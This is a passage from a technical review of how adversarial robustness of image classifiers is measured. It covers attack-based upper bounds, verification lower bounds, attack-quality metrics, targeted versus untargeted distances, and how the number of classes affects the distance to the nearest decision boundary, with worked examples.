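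| 4 | 0.25 | success | 0.2 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.225 | failure | 0.225 to 0.25 |

The evaluator reports the upper end, 0.25. Each run halves the interval, so ten runs would reduce it to less than 0.001.

Now suppose that on run 3 the attack fails to find an adversarial perturbation that exists. Bisection then rules out all perturbations below 0.3 and continues with budgets of 0.35 and 0.325. After five runs the answer is 0.325, about 40% too large, and no later run can correct it because all later budgets are above 0.3. The upper end of the interval is still a valid upper bound on the smallest perturbation, but the lower end is only the largest budget at which the attack failed, so it was never a valid lower bound.

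A fixed-budget attack can also measure distance if it takes very small steps and stops as soon as the label changes. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, do this with projected gradient descent and steps of 0.0003 under ℓ∞. They had to write the stopping rule themselves because the attacks in their library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, used their whole budget. Under ℓ2, Carlini and Wagner's attack generally found smaller perturbations but took about 40 times as long on an ordinarily trained network.

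The standard fixed-budget test is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with preset parameters. Two are versions of APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically, and each uses a different loss function. The third is FAB, and the fourth is the Square attack, a random search that uses no gradients. AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at one budget, so a full robustness–perturbation curve requires a separate evaluation at each budget.

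### Lower bounds and verification

A lower bound is a radius within which provably no perturbation changes the label. One way to obtain it is to bound how fast the correct class's lead over the other classes can fall. If the lead falls by at most K per unit of distance everywhere within a radius R, the label cannot change at any distance below the smaller of lead / K and R.

In the one-pixel network, DeepFool's first step gives an upper bound of 0.3. Within that radius the pixel stays between 0 and 0.5, and the lead, whose slope is −2v, falls by at most 1.0 per unit. This proves that the distance is at least 0.12 / 1.0 = 0.12. If a better attack reduces the upper bound to 0.2, the pixel stays between 0 and 0.4, the steepest slope is 0.8, and the lower bound rises to 0.15. The two bounds then bracket the true distance between 0.15 and 0.2.

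Exact verification closes the gap, but only for small networks. Many networks alternate linear layers with units that replace negative values with zero. For any fixed choice of which units output zero, the network is linear and the smallest perturbation is easy to compute. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ such combinations, which is about 10¹⁵ for fifty units. The first layer of Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network applies 64 filters across a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, which makes more than 50,000 units. A verifier doesn't have to try both states of a unit that cannot switch within the radius, but in a large network too many other units usually remain. Faster methods calculate a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. They give valid lower bounds on the smallest perturbation, but the ranges tend to widen with every layer, so the bound for a deep network may be close to zero.

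Siedel and colleagues tried to bound the distance from above and below on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. They got the upper bound by running their small-step attack and a second attack chosen for the norm, then keeping the smaller result for each picture. They got the lower bound from CLEVER, which estimates K by sampling random points around the picture, measuring the gradient at each and extrapolating to the steepest value. This lower bound isn't guaranteed, because if the samples miss the steepest region, the estimate of K can be too small, which makes the supposed bound too high.

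They tested an ordinary network, one trained on randomly corrupted pictures and one trained adversarially. The averages under ℓ2 were:

| Training | CLEVER (lower end) | Attacks (upper end) | Pictures with CLEVER above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.090 | 0.146 | 15% |
| Random corruptions | 0.161 | 0.305 | 17% |
| Adversarial | 0.402 | 1.778 | 14% |

This table doesn't settle the ranking, because some of its lower ends, which come from CLEVER, are wrong. If they were valid, no stronger attack could reverse the order, because each network's lower end is above the upper end of the network before it. A lower bound must be wrong if it is larger than a perturbation known to succeed. This happened for 14% to 17% of pictures, depending on the network, and under ℓ∞ for 54% of pictures on the network trained with random corruptions. The true error rates may be higher, because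 a CLEVER value can be below the attack's distance and still above the true smallest distance. Siedel and colleagues suspect that the network trained with random corruptions is smooth in random directions but steep in others, which would mislead a method based on random sampling. CLEVER was also slow, at 19 to 32 hours per network. Siedel and colleagues conclude that reliable lower bounds need verification with guarantees.

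### Measuring the quality of an attack

Without a reliable lower bound, nobody knows how far an attack's answer is from the truth. Evaluators can only measure how far it is from the best answer that any attack has found. For a pool of attacks, the attack frontier is the smallest distance per picture,

d*(x) = min over attacks a of d_a(x)

Cinà and colleagues built their AttackBench benchmark on this idea, and Scionis and colleagues call the resulting score the Attack Optimality Index:

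AOI(a) = ( R(0) · E − A_a ) / ( R(0) · E − A* )

R(0) is the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, and E is the budget at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. A_a is the area under attack a's robustness–perturbation curve up to E, and A* is the area under the frontier's curve. If an attack never succeeded within E, the area under its curve would be R(0) · E. An index of 0 therefore means no success within E, and an index of 1 means that the attack matches the frontier at every budget.

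Suppose a network mislabels one of five pictures, the frontier distances are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and one attack finds 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Then E is 0.6 and R(0) · E is 0.48. The frontier's area is its mean distance, 0.32. The attack's area is 0.34, because the last distance counts only up to 0.6. The index is (0.48 − 0.34) / (0.48 − 0.32) = 0.875. This is 12.5% below 1, although the attack's area is only about 6% too large, so the index does not directly give the error in the mean distance. The index also depends on the pool of attacks, because the frontier leaves out any perturbation that they all fail to find.

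Scionis and colleagues used the index to build ensembles of attacks. Their pool had seven algorithms, including the Fast Minimum-Norm attack and a new version of APGD that adjusts its radius in a similar way. Each could also aim at the nine most likely wrong classes, with any wrong label still counting as a success, and five of the seven could run again from five random starting points. Starting with no attacks, a greedy procedure repeatedly added queries (forward or backward passes through the network) to whichever attack raised the average index most per query. The researchers chose ensembles with totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries using 17 of their 30 models, then tested them on the other 13. At each total, the average index on the 13 models was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the 17, so the ensembles worked about as well on new models.

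They then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack. The table shows the number of held-out models, out of 13, on which the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack, measured by the index over the whole curve and by robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budget.

| Norm | Whole curve | Usual budget | Ensemble's mean robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack's, at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
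| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The ensemble outperforms AutoAttack most clearly under ℓ2. Under that norm, one ImageNet model still classified 20.3% of pictures correctly when attacked with AutoAttack, but only 15.5% when attacked with the ensemble. AutoAttack remains slightly better under ℓ∞ at the usual budget for that norm, for which researchers have tuned attacks most.

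The whole-curve comparison probably favours the ensembles, because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as they do and doesn't include AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues also had to approximate AutoAttack's curve by joining ten measured points with straight lines, which lie above the true curve wherever it bends upwards. The comparison at a single budget avoids both problems, but it favours AutoAttack because the ensembles were not built for that budget. AutoAttack also often needed fewer queries at that budget, between about 200 and 7,000. The pool contains only attacks that use gradients, so a defence that makes gradients uninformative could cause all of them to fail.

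An attack's results can depend more on the software library than on the algorithm. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises tests of 102 attacks on nine networks. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in one library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library that Siedel and colleagues used. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the loss function and the number of restarts. Siedel and colleagues' poor results with DeepFool may therefore be due more to the library than to DeepFool itself. According to the 2025 paper, tests can also be unfair because researchers choose different models and metrics and allow some attacks far more computation than others.

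### How a weak attack reverses a comparison

An attack that overestimated every distance by the same amount would still rank networks correctly, but the error can be much larger on one network than on another. Suppose network A has a true mean distance of 0.40 and network B has one of 0.45. If the attack overestimates A's mean by 0.10 and B's by 0.02, the measured means are 0.50 and 0.47, so A wrongly appears more robust than B.

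Defensive distillation, from 2016, is an extreme case. It trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every picture. The defence had mostly made adversarial perturbations harder to find, so using the older attacks to compare it with an ordinary network would have greatly overstated its robustness.

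Two good attacks can rank networks differently when their robust accuracies are close. In Scionis and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ2 budget, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations has a robust accuracy of 70.9% under AutoAttack, and one trained against ℓ2 perturbations has 70.3%. Under the 12,000-query ensemble, the figures are 70.1% and 70.4%, which reverses the order. These gaps are only a few of the 1,000 pictures, so the two networks are probably about equally robust at that budget.

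*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) shows a larger error. It compares ℓ1 attacks with and without a cap on how much any single pixel value may change. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so an attack that always found a perturbation when one existed would succeed at least as often without the cap. Yet on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of 800 pictures without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped attack missed perturbations on at least 122 pictures. The uncapped attack succeeded on 89% for ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, which makes ViT-B/16 look more robust by about 25 percentage points. Counting the perturbations found with the cap for ViT-B/16 reduces the gap to about 10 points, although the uncapped attack also missed some perturbations on ResNet-50.

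More computation reduces such errors but may not remove them. On 700 pictures with ResNet-50, APGD with a looser cap of 64/255 had a 4-point advantage over the uncapped version after one run. Keeping the best of five runs for each picture reduced the advantage to 2 points.

The search can be harder for a network with more classes. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack on the three-pixel dog stopped at the cat boundary and missed the nearer airplane boundary, an error that is impossible with two labels. If this happens often, the measured distance for the network with more classes will be too large, making the network look more robust than it is.

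To save computation when comparing models, Scionis and colleagues propose rejecting a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new model's curve further. This doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, since a better attack might lower its curve as well. Only a valid lower bound for the established model would rule this out. Without one, extra effort is most useful for attacking the model that appears more robust, because a stronger attack on the other can only widen the gap.

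## What counts as success in untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack on a photograph of a cat succeeds when the network returns any label other than "cat", while a targeted attack succeeds only when the network returns a chosen label, such as "dog". The two attacks can give very different distances for the same photograph.

### The two conditions

An untargeted attack succeeds when the network gives any class other than the correct class y. In terms of scores, the change δ has to satisfy

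f_y(x + δ) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x + δ) ≤ 0

A targeted attack succeeds only when the network gives a class t that the attacker chose in advance:

max_{j≠t} f_j(x + δ) − f_t(x + δ) ≤ 0

The dog photograph has scores of 2.1 for dog, 1.3 for cat and −0.4 for airplane. The left side therefore starts at 2.1 − 1.3 = 0.8 for an untargeted attack or one targeted at cat, and at 2.1 − (−0.4) = 2.5 for one targeted at airplane.

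A targeted attack succeeds only if the target class scores higher than every other class, not just the correct one. Suppose a perturbation changes a dog image's scores to 1.0 for dog, 1.4 for cat and 1.2 for airplane. An untargeted attack has succeeded, and so has one targeted at cat. An attack targeted at airplane has not succeeded, because cat scores higher than airplane, even though airplane scores higher than dog.

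Both conditions count a tie between class scores as a success. If ties didn't count, there would be no smallest perturbation, because the attacker could always stop a little closer to the boundary. In practice, attacks go slightly past the boundary, which barely changes the distance.

### The smallest targeted distance

Let d_t(x) be the norm of the smallest change that satisfies the targeted condition for class t. The untargeted distance is then the smallest of the targeted distances:

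d(x, y) = min over t ≠ y of d_t(x)

If a change satisfies the targeted condition for some wrong class t, then t scores at least as high as every other class, including y. This meets the untargeted condition, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success, and d(x, y) cannot be larger than any d_t(x).

Let t be the wrong class with the highest score after the smallest change that satisfies the untargeted condition. By definition, t scores at least as high as every other wrong class, and it scores at least as high as y because the untargeted attack succeeded. The same change therefore satisfies the targeted condition for t, so d_t(x) is no larger than d(x, y). Together the two steps give the equality.

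The proof doesn't depend on the norm or the kind of network. If no valid image gets the label t, d_t(x) is infinite and does not affect the minimum.

With only two classes, there is one wrong class t, so both conditions become f_y − f_t ≤ 0. Untargeted and targeted attacks on a two-label dog network therefore have the same goal and the same distance. A ten-class network has nine targeted distances for each picture, and the untargeted distance is the smallest of them.

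### An example in the plane

A classifier with two input features makes the difference easy to draw. It has a centre for each class, at (0, 0) for dog, (4, 0) for cat and (0, 6) for airplane, and it labels each input with the class of the nearest centre. As a score one can use the negative squared distance to the centre,

f_k(x) = −‖x − c_k‖₂²

where c_k is the centre of class k. The boundaries are straight lines. If u and v are the two features, dog and cat tie where u = 2, dog and airplane where v = 3, and cat and airplane where v = (2u + 5)/3. The three lines meet at the point (2, 3). The dog region is everything with u at most 2 and v at most 3.

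The table gives the ℓ2 distances for three inputs, all of which the classifier labels correctly.

| Input | Distance to dog | Distance to cat | Distance to airplane | Untargeted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (0.5, 0) | – | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Cat (3.5, 3.5) | 1.581 | – | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| Airplane (0, 5) | 2.0 | 2.828 | – | 2.0 |

For the dog input, the shortest way into the cat region is to move right by 1.5, and the shortest way into the airplane region is to move up by 3.

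The cat input is 1.5 from the line where dog and cat tie, but 1.581 from the dog region. The nearest point on that line is (2, 3.5), where dog and cat both score −16.25 and airplane scores −10.25, so the label is airplane. Moving further left doesn't help, because airplane beats dog wherever v is above 3. The nearest point where dog ties for the highest score is the corner at (2, 3), at a distance of √(1.5² + 0.5²), or 1.581. Similarly, the airplane input is 2.774 from the cat–airplane line, but the nearest point on that line is labeled dog, so the distance to the cat region is the distance to the same corner, 2.828.

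For a linear model, dividing the difference between two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their weight vectors gives the distance from the input to the line where those classes tie. A third class may score higher than both at that point, so this distance can be too small for a targeted attack. For an untargeted attack, the smallest such distance over all the wrong classes is still correct. When the input reaches the nearest line where its own class ties with another, it has not yet crossed any of the other such lines, so no third class can be ahead.

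### Best, average and worst case

Carlini and Wagner report targeted distances in three ways, named from the attacker's point of view. In the best case, they attack every wrong class and keep the smallest change needed. In the worst case, they keep the largest, and in the average case, they attack one wrong class picked at random. For the cat input in the plane, the best case is 0.416, the worst case is 1.581, and the average over random draws would be about 1.0.

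On 1,000 handwritten digits, their best loss function gave mean ℓ2 distances of 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 for the best, average and worst case. The same network looks about three times as robust in the worst case as in the best case. By the identity above, the best-case distance equals the untargeted distance if the attack finds the true minimum for each target.

These means are easy to misread when some attacks fail, because Carlini and Wagner average over successful attacks only. With a loss function based on probabilities, the mean was 4.55 in the best case and 2.93 in the worst, although the worst case should need the larger perturbation. The attack succeeded on 80% of digits in the best case but only 18% in the worst, so the 2.93 is an average over the few digits for which the attack reached even the hardest target.

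The ImageNet experiments used 100 randomly sampled targets because trying all 999 wrong classes took too long. Such a sample contains the nearest class only about one time in ten. The best-case figure is therefore often larger than the untargeted distance, and the worst-case figure is often too small.

Other papers use "worst case" from the defender's point of view. Scionis and colleagues apply it to the smallest distance that any run in their pool of attacks finds, including runs aimed at different classes. This is closer to Carlini and Wagner's best case. A reader who sees a "worst-case distance" therefore has to check whether it is the smallest or the largest result.

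### Separating the goal from the search

The untargeted distance can be measured either by running an untargeted attack or by running a targeted attack at every wrong class and keeping the smallest result. A perfect solver would return the same number both ways, but real solvers can get stuck at a perturbation that isn't the smallest. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as more efficient but often less accurate, and left it out of their paper for that reason. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack's error on the three-pixel dog is an example of this inaccuracy.

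A search can also aim at a class without having to reach it. Scionis and colleagues aim some runs at a particular class but count any wrong label as a success. Suppose such a run starts from the cat input in the plane, aims at dog and moves straight left towards the dog–cat line. After it has moved 0.75, the label changes to airplane, so the untargeted distance is at most 0.75. The run has not succeeded as a targeted attack on dog, and it will never produce that label if it keeps moving left.

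Xu and Tan (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, measured how much an untargeted search can miss. The paper is about privacy: it uses the distance to the boundary to guess whether a picture was in a network's training set. Its attack, HopSkipJump, sees only the network's labels. It starts from a picture that already has a wrong label, finds the boundary between that picture and the original, and then works its way along the boundary towards the original. Xu and Tan compared three versions on 200 correctly classified pictures:

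- The untargeted version makes a single run from a random starting picture with any wrong label.
- The "all-targeted" version makes a separate run for every wrong class, starting from a picture of that class, and keeps the smallest distance.
- The "multi-targeted" version starts in the same way but drops the classes with the largest distances as it goes along, which saves queries.

Xu and Tan counted how often each version came within 10% of the shortest distance that any of the three had found. The untargeted version did so on 107 of the 200 pictures, the multi-targeted version on 199 and the all-targeted version on all 200. The untargeted distance was clearly too large on the other 93 pictures. These counts don't show how close any version came to the true minimum, which could be smaller than the shortest distance found.

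The cause seems to be the class in which the search starts. Xu and Tan repeated the untargeted attack ten times per picture and called the distance stable if its standard deviation across the runs was less than a tenth of its mean. On CIFAR-10, all ten runs ended in the same class for 93 pictures, and 92 of these had stable distances. For the other 107 pictures, the runs ended in different classes, and 44 had stable distances. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the runs ended in different classes for 162 of the 200 pictures.

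This is good evidence that one untargeted run of HopSkipJump isn't enough, but weaker evidence that targeting itself helps. On a ten-class network, targeting every other class in turn uses nine times as many queries as one untargeted run, and Xu and Tan did not compare it with the best of nine untargeted runs. An attack that can use gradients also depends less on its starting image.

### Which classes to try

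Trying every wrong class as the target takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. AutoAttack therefore aims its targeted attacks only at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. These include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they may not include the nearest class, because a lower-scoring class can have a closer boundary.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, choose the nine targets by estimated distance instead. Their method, MALT, takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest scores and computes for each class j

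(f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖

MALT then runs APGD targeted at the nine classes with the smallest values. These values come from the distance formula for a linear model, with gradients in place of weights. MALT computes this estimate once, at the original picture, while DeepFool recomputes it after every step. For the three-pixel dog, ranking by score would put cat first, but MALT would put airplane first because its boundary is 0.2 away and cat's is 0.3.

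Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on nine adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on a few more. In one of these extra cases, the successful target class had only the 52nd-highest score. Robust accuracy was only 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack, and the largest difference on ImageNet was three images out of 5,000. The main benefit was speed: MALT ran 3.4 to 5.2 times as fast. Ranking all the ImageNet classes instead of the top 100 didn't change robust accuracy on the one network they tried, which stayed at 59.84%.

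These results are limited evidence about distances. The tests used one fixed ℓ∞ budget per dataset, so they show whether a perturbation exists within that budget but not how small it could be. A poor choice of targets could make many measured distances too large without changing the number of successful attacks at that budget. Melamed and colleagues also derive their ranking for ℓ2, whereas for a linear model under ℓ∞ the denominator should be the ℓ1 norm.

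The ensembles of Scionis and colleagues show how useful targeted runs are compared with other uses of the same computation. The table shows how their selection procedure divided 12,000 queries under each norm.

| Norm | Basic untargeted runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

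With only 4,000 queries, the procedure selected no targeted runs under any norm. Targeting seems worthwhile only after options that need fewer queries have run out, and under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ random restarts nearly always achieved more per query. However, the selection rules may have put targeting at a disadvantage. A run at one class could not receive more queries than the run at the next higher-scoring class, so the procedure could target the ninth class only by spending at least as many queries on each of the first eight. Finding the nearest class this way takes many queries if it is far down the list, as in some of Melamed's examples.

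### The loss function and rounding errors

A targeted attack can also succeed where an untargeted one with the same goal fails, because the two use different loss functions. Suppose a two-label network scores "dog" 20 higher than "not dog". An untargeted attack would typically increase the cross-entropy loss −log p_dog, where p_dog is the probability of "dog", and a targeted attack would decrease −log p_not-dog. In exact arithmetic, following either gradient changes the picture in the same direction, but the gradients differ in size. The untargeted gradient is proportional to p_not-dog, about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the targeted gradient is proportional to p_dog, almost 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_dog rounds to exactly 1, and the part of the untargeted gradient that should lower the dog score disappears.

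Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analyze gradient errors in untargeted and targeted attacks, before and after the attack succeeds. In an untargeted attack, the main term of the gradient vanishes before success, when the network assigns a very high probability to the correct class. In a targeted attack, it vanishes after success, when the network assigns a very high probability to the target class, and this does less harm because the attack has already succeeded. To reduce the errors, they multiply all the scores by a factor, recomputed at every step, before computing the loss.

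The effect can be large. Under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, one CIFAR-10 network kept 79.1% accuracy with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and 40.1% with the rescaled one, close to the 39.8% that AutoAttack found. A loss based on score differences, like the one Carlini and Wagner use, involves no exponentials and also reduced the network's accuracy to 40.1%. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks tested under ℓ∞, rescaling lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points. Yu and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks, so their results don't show whether a targeted loss would have done as well.

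### Choosing a goal

If any wrong label would be a failure, the untargeted distance is the right measure, whatever search method the evaluator uses. It also matches the usual definition of robust accuracy. Its weakness is that it counts all mistakes equally. Suppose a network has separate labels for two breeds of terrier that even dog owners confuse. If a tiny change switches the label from one breed to the other, the untargeted distance is close to zero, even if switching it to "cat" would take a large change. Confusing the breeds is a failure for a user who wants to know the breed, but not for one who only wants to find dogs.

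A targeted attack makes sense when one particular mistake matters. Carlini and Wagner mention an attacker who alters malware until a classifier labels it benign. If the classifier also distinguishes families of malware, an untargeted attack may only move the file from one family to another, which doesn't help the attacker. The distance to "benign" measures the actual risk, though it gives no information about other mistakes.

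Picking one target at random is harder to justify as a measure of robustness. If one of nine wrong classes is very close and the other eight are far away, a random target misses the close one eight times out of nine. On Carlini and Wagner's digits, the average-case perturbation was 79% larger than the best-case one. Random targets also make it hard to compare networks with different labels, because the networks may not have the same possible targets. A two-label dog network has only one wrong label for each picture, so its average, best and worst cases are identical, while those of a ten-class network can differ widely.

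## How the number of classes changes the distance to the nearest boundary

A ten-label network could have a smaller mean distance to the nearest boundary than a two-label network for two reasons. It has more wrong labels that a perturbation can reach (the counting effect), and training on different labels puts the boundaries themselves in different places (the learning effect). Regrouping the labels of a single trained network is enough to show the counting effect, but observing the learning effect requires training a second network on different labels.

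### Merging the classes of a fixed network

Take a trained network, leave its weights alone, and replace every answer of "cat" or "airplane" with "not dog". In general, let m(k) be the group that contains label k, so the merged answer is m(ŷ(x)). For an input x with correct label y, the minimal perturbation distance d(x, y) then becomes

d_m(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ subject to m(ŷ(x + δ)) ≠ m(y)

If a change δ puts the answer in the wrong group, the answer can't be y, because y belongs to the right group. Every change that succeeds after merging therefore also succeeds before it. The new minimum runs over the same changes or fewer, so it cannot be smaller:

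d_m(x, y) ≥ d(x, y)

Merging classes therefore never shrinks the distance from a correctly classified input to the nearest boundary, for any norm or network. The proof assumes that merging acts on the network's final label. A rule that adds up the probabilities of all the "not dog" classes before choosing a label creates new boundaries, so the distance may shrink.

In the plane example with three class centres, the dog, cat and airplane inputs had untargeted distances of 1.5, 0.416 and 2.0. Merging cat and airplane into one class changes only the cat's distance, which rises to 1.581, the distance to the dog region. The mean rises from 1.31 to 1.69, an increase of 30%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The dog's distance can't change, because the same answers are wrong for a dog as before.

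### The minimum of many distances

The untargeted distance is the smallest of the K − 1 targeted distances, and the minimum of a longer list tends to be smaller. Suppose that these distances are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A picture withstands a budget ε if all K − 1 distances are larger than ε, which has probability (1 − ε)^(K−1). The area under this curve is the mean distance:

∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^(K−1) dε = 1/K

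The mean distance to the nearest boundary is 0.5 for two classes, 0.1 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. At a perturbation budget of 0.05, robust accuracy would be 95% with two classes and 63% with ten.

Merging ten equally common classes into "dog" and "not dog" would bring the mean distance to the nearest boundary back up to 0.46, not 0.5. For the nine-tenths of pictures that don't show a dog, only the distance to "dog" now matters, and it averages 0.5. A picture of a dog can still be changed into any of the nine other classes, so the mean for dog pictures stays at 0.1.

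In real networks, the distance to the nearest boundary should fall more slowly than 1/K, because a picture's distances to different boundaries are correlated. The correct class's score is part of its lead over every other class, so a blurred picture of a dog with a low dog score may be close to many boundaries at once, while a clear picture may be far from all of them. In the extreme case where a picture's distances are all equal, the mean distance to the nearest boundary stays at 0.5 however many classes there are.

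Adding a class also doesn't change the minimum distance if that class has no boundary with the picture's own class, or only a distant one. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, leave such classes out of part of their analysis. The uniform distribution also exaggerates the fall because it allows distances close to zero. If the distances were uniform between 0.5 and 1 instead, going from two classes to ten would only lower the mean minimum from 0.75 to 0.55.

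On Carlini and Wagner's handwritten digits, the mean best-case distance was 56% of the average-case distance. It would have been 20% if the distances had been independent and uniformly distributed.

### An upper limit for every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derive an upper limit on robustness that applies to all classifiers, whatever their training. They assume that a generator g produces the pictures from a latent vector z, a list of random numbers that each follow a standard normal distribution. The generator has to be smooth, so that a small change to z makes only a small change to the picture:

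‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω( ‖z − z′‖₂ )

where ω is an increasing function. A classifier of pictures then also divides the space of latent vectors into K regions, one per label. If the K labels are equally likely, the share of pictures whose label changes under some latent change of size s or less is at least

1 − K · (1 − Φ(a + s)), with a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is below t, so it exceeds a with probability 1/K. By the smoothness assumption, a latent change of size s moves the image by at most ω(s).

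The limit comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. It implies that, among all regions with a given probability, one with a single flat boundary has the smallest share of its points near the boundary. With two equally likely classes, the average distance is largest when the boundary passes through the centre of the distribution, and it is then 0.80. For a class with a probability of one tenth, the average distance is largest when the class occupies everything beyond 1.28 in some direction. The normal distribution thins out quickly there, so most of these points are close to the boundary, and their average distance from it is 0.47. The general formula gives the following limits.

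| Equally likely classes | Pictures within a latent distance of 1 of a boundary | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 68% | at most 0.80 |
| 10 | at least 89% | at most 0.47 |
| 100 | at least 96% | at most 0.34 |
| 1,000 | at least 98% | at most 0.28 |

For comparison, the latent vectors in the paper's experiments have 100 entries and a typical length of about 10.

For K of at least 5, the paper also gives a simpler but weaker formula, in which the share is at least

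1 − √(π/2) · exp(−s²/2) · exp( −s · √(log(K² / (4π log K))) )

(In the last factor, the published version has the distance in image space instead of s, apparently by mistake, since the proof uses latent distances.) The last factor shrinks as K grows, so the guaranteed share rises. At s = 1, the share is 75% for ten classes and 96% for 1,000. The corresponding limit on the mean latent distance is log(4π log K) / √(2 log K), which falls only logarithmically.

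When only a tenth of the pictures show dogs, "dog" and "not dog" are not equally likely, so the general version of the bound applies. Merging the other nine classes of the ten-class task into "not dog" leaves the limit on the mean latent distance at 0.47 for dogs and raises it from 0.47 to 1.48 for all other pictures. This matches the merging inequality, under which the distance can increase only for pictures in the merged group.

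Real networks are far less robust than the bound allows, so the bound does not show that networks with more classes are less robust. On CIFAR-10 it implies that a quarter of pictures have an adversarial perturbation no larger than 10% of the picture's norm. The measured figure was 0.2% for an adversarially trained network and about 0.02% for two ordinary ones. A two-class network has a higher limit than a ten-class one but could still be less robust. The experiments used only ten-class tasks, so they did not test the dependence on the number of classes.

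### Bounds that seemed to point the other way

The 2018 paper contrasts its result with the 2016 bounds of Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, in which the probability of fooling a classifier seems to fall as classes are added. Those bounds concern an attacker who can only change a picture of n pixels within a randomly chosen subspace of r dimensions. For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation in that subspace is about √(n/r) times the ordinary minimal distance, with probability above

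1 − 2(K + 1)η

A smaller η makes this guarantee more likely to hold but less precise. With η = 0.005, the probability that it holds is at least 97% for two classes and 89% for ten. For a hundred classes, the lower bound on this probability is negative and therefore uninformative.

This doesn't mean that more classes make a network harder to fool, because the theorem compares two distances for the same network. K enters only because the proof adds up the chances that the estimate fails for each class in order to rule out an unexpectedly small perturbation. The part that guarantees a perturbation of the stated size doesn't depend on K. The two papers therefore don't really conflict.

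Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, derive a guarantee of the opposite kind, a radius within which no perturbation changes the label. They assume that each signal is a combination of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary, and that the classifier recovers this combination and applies linear scores to it. Rearranging their condition, the label is safe from any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

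√(1 − δ) · O / (2φ)

where O is the smallest lead of the correct class over any other class on any example, φ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes, and δ measures how much the dictionary distorts lengths. Romano and colleagues point out that φ grows with the number of classes, which shrinks the safe radius. O can also only fall when there are more competing classes.

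As in the linear distance formula, the radius is a lead divided by a weight difference, but here the divisor is the largest weight difference between any two classes, even if neither is the correct one. In the three-pixel example, O/φ for the dog picture is 0.9 / 3 = 0.30 with only dog and cat. Adding airplane raises φ to 6.16, the distance between the cat and airplane weights, so O/φ falls to 0.15, while the true distance falls only from 0.3 to 0.2. The argument also keeps the existing weights fixed while adding classes, so it describes the counting effect, whereas retraining could change all the weights.

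### Similar classes with their number held fixed

A dog classifier probably loses more robustness from an added class of wolves than from one of airplanes. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Dataset Granularity*, tested how much such similarity matters using CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They measured how well an ImageNet network's internal features separated each pair of species, and then chose three subsets of 50 species:

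- For the easy subset, they started with the best-separated pair and kept adding the species with the best average separation from those already chosen.
- For the hard subset, they started with very similar pairs and kept adding the species most similar to one already chosen.
- They picked the third subset at random.

They then fine-tuned the same pretrained ResNet-50 on each subset and attacked it with DeepFool. The distances are relative to the size of the picture.

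| Subset of 50 species | Mean relative distance | Accuracy after at most 5 steps of DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.0095 | 1.07% |
| Random | 0.0159 | 3.74% |
| Easy | 0.0216 | 6.94% |

Each network had 49 wrong classes, but the mean distance to the nearest boundary was 2.3 times as large on the easy subset as on the hard one. If the distances to the wrong classes were independent and uniform, the number of classes would have to increase from 50 to about 114 to change the mean that much.

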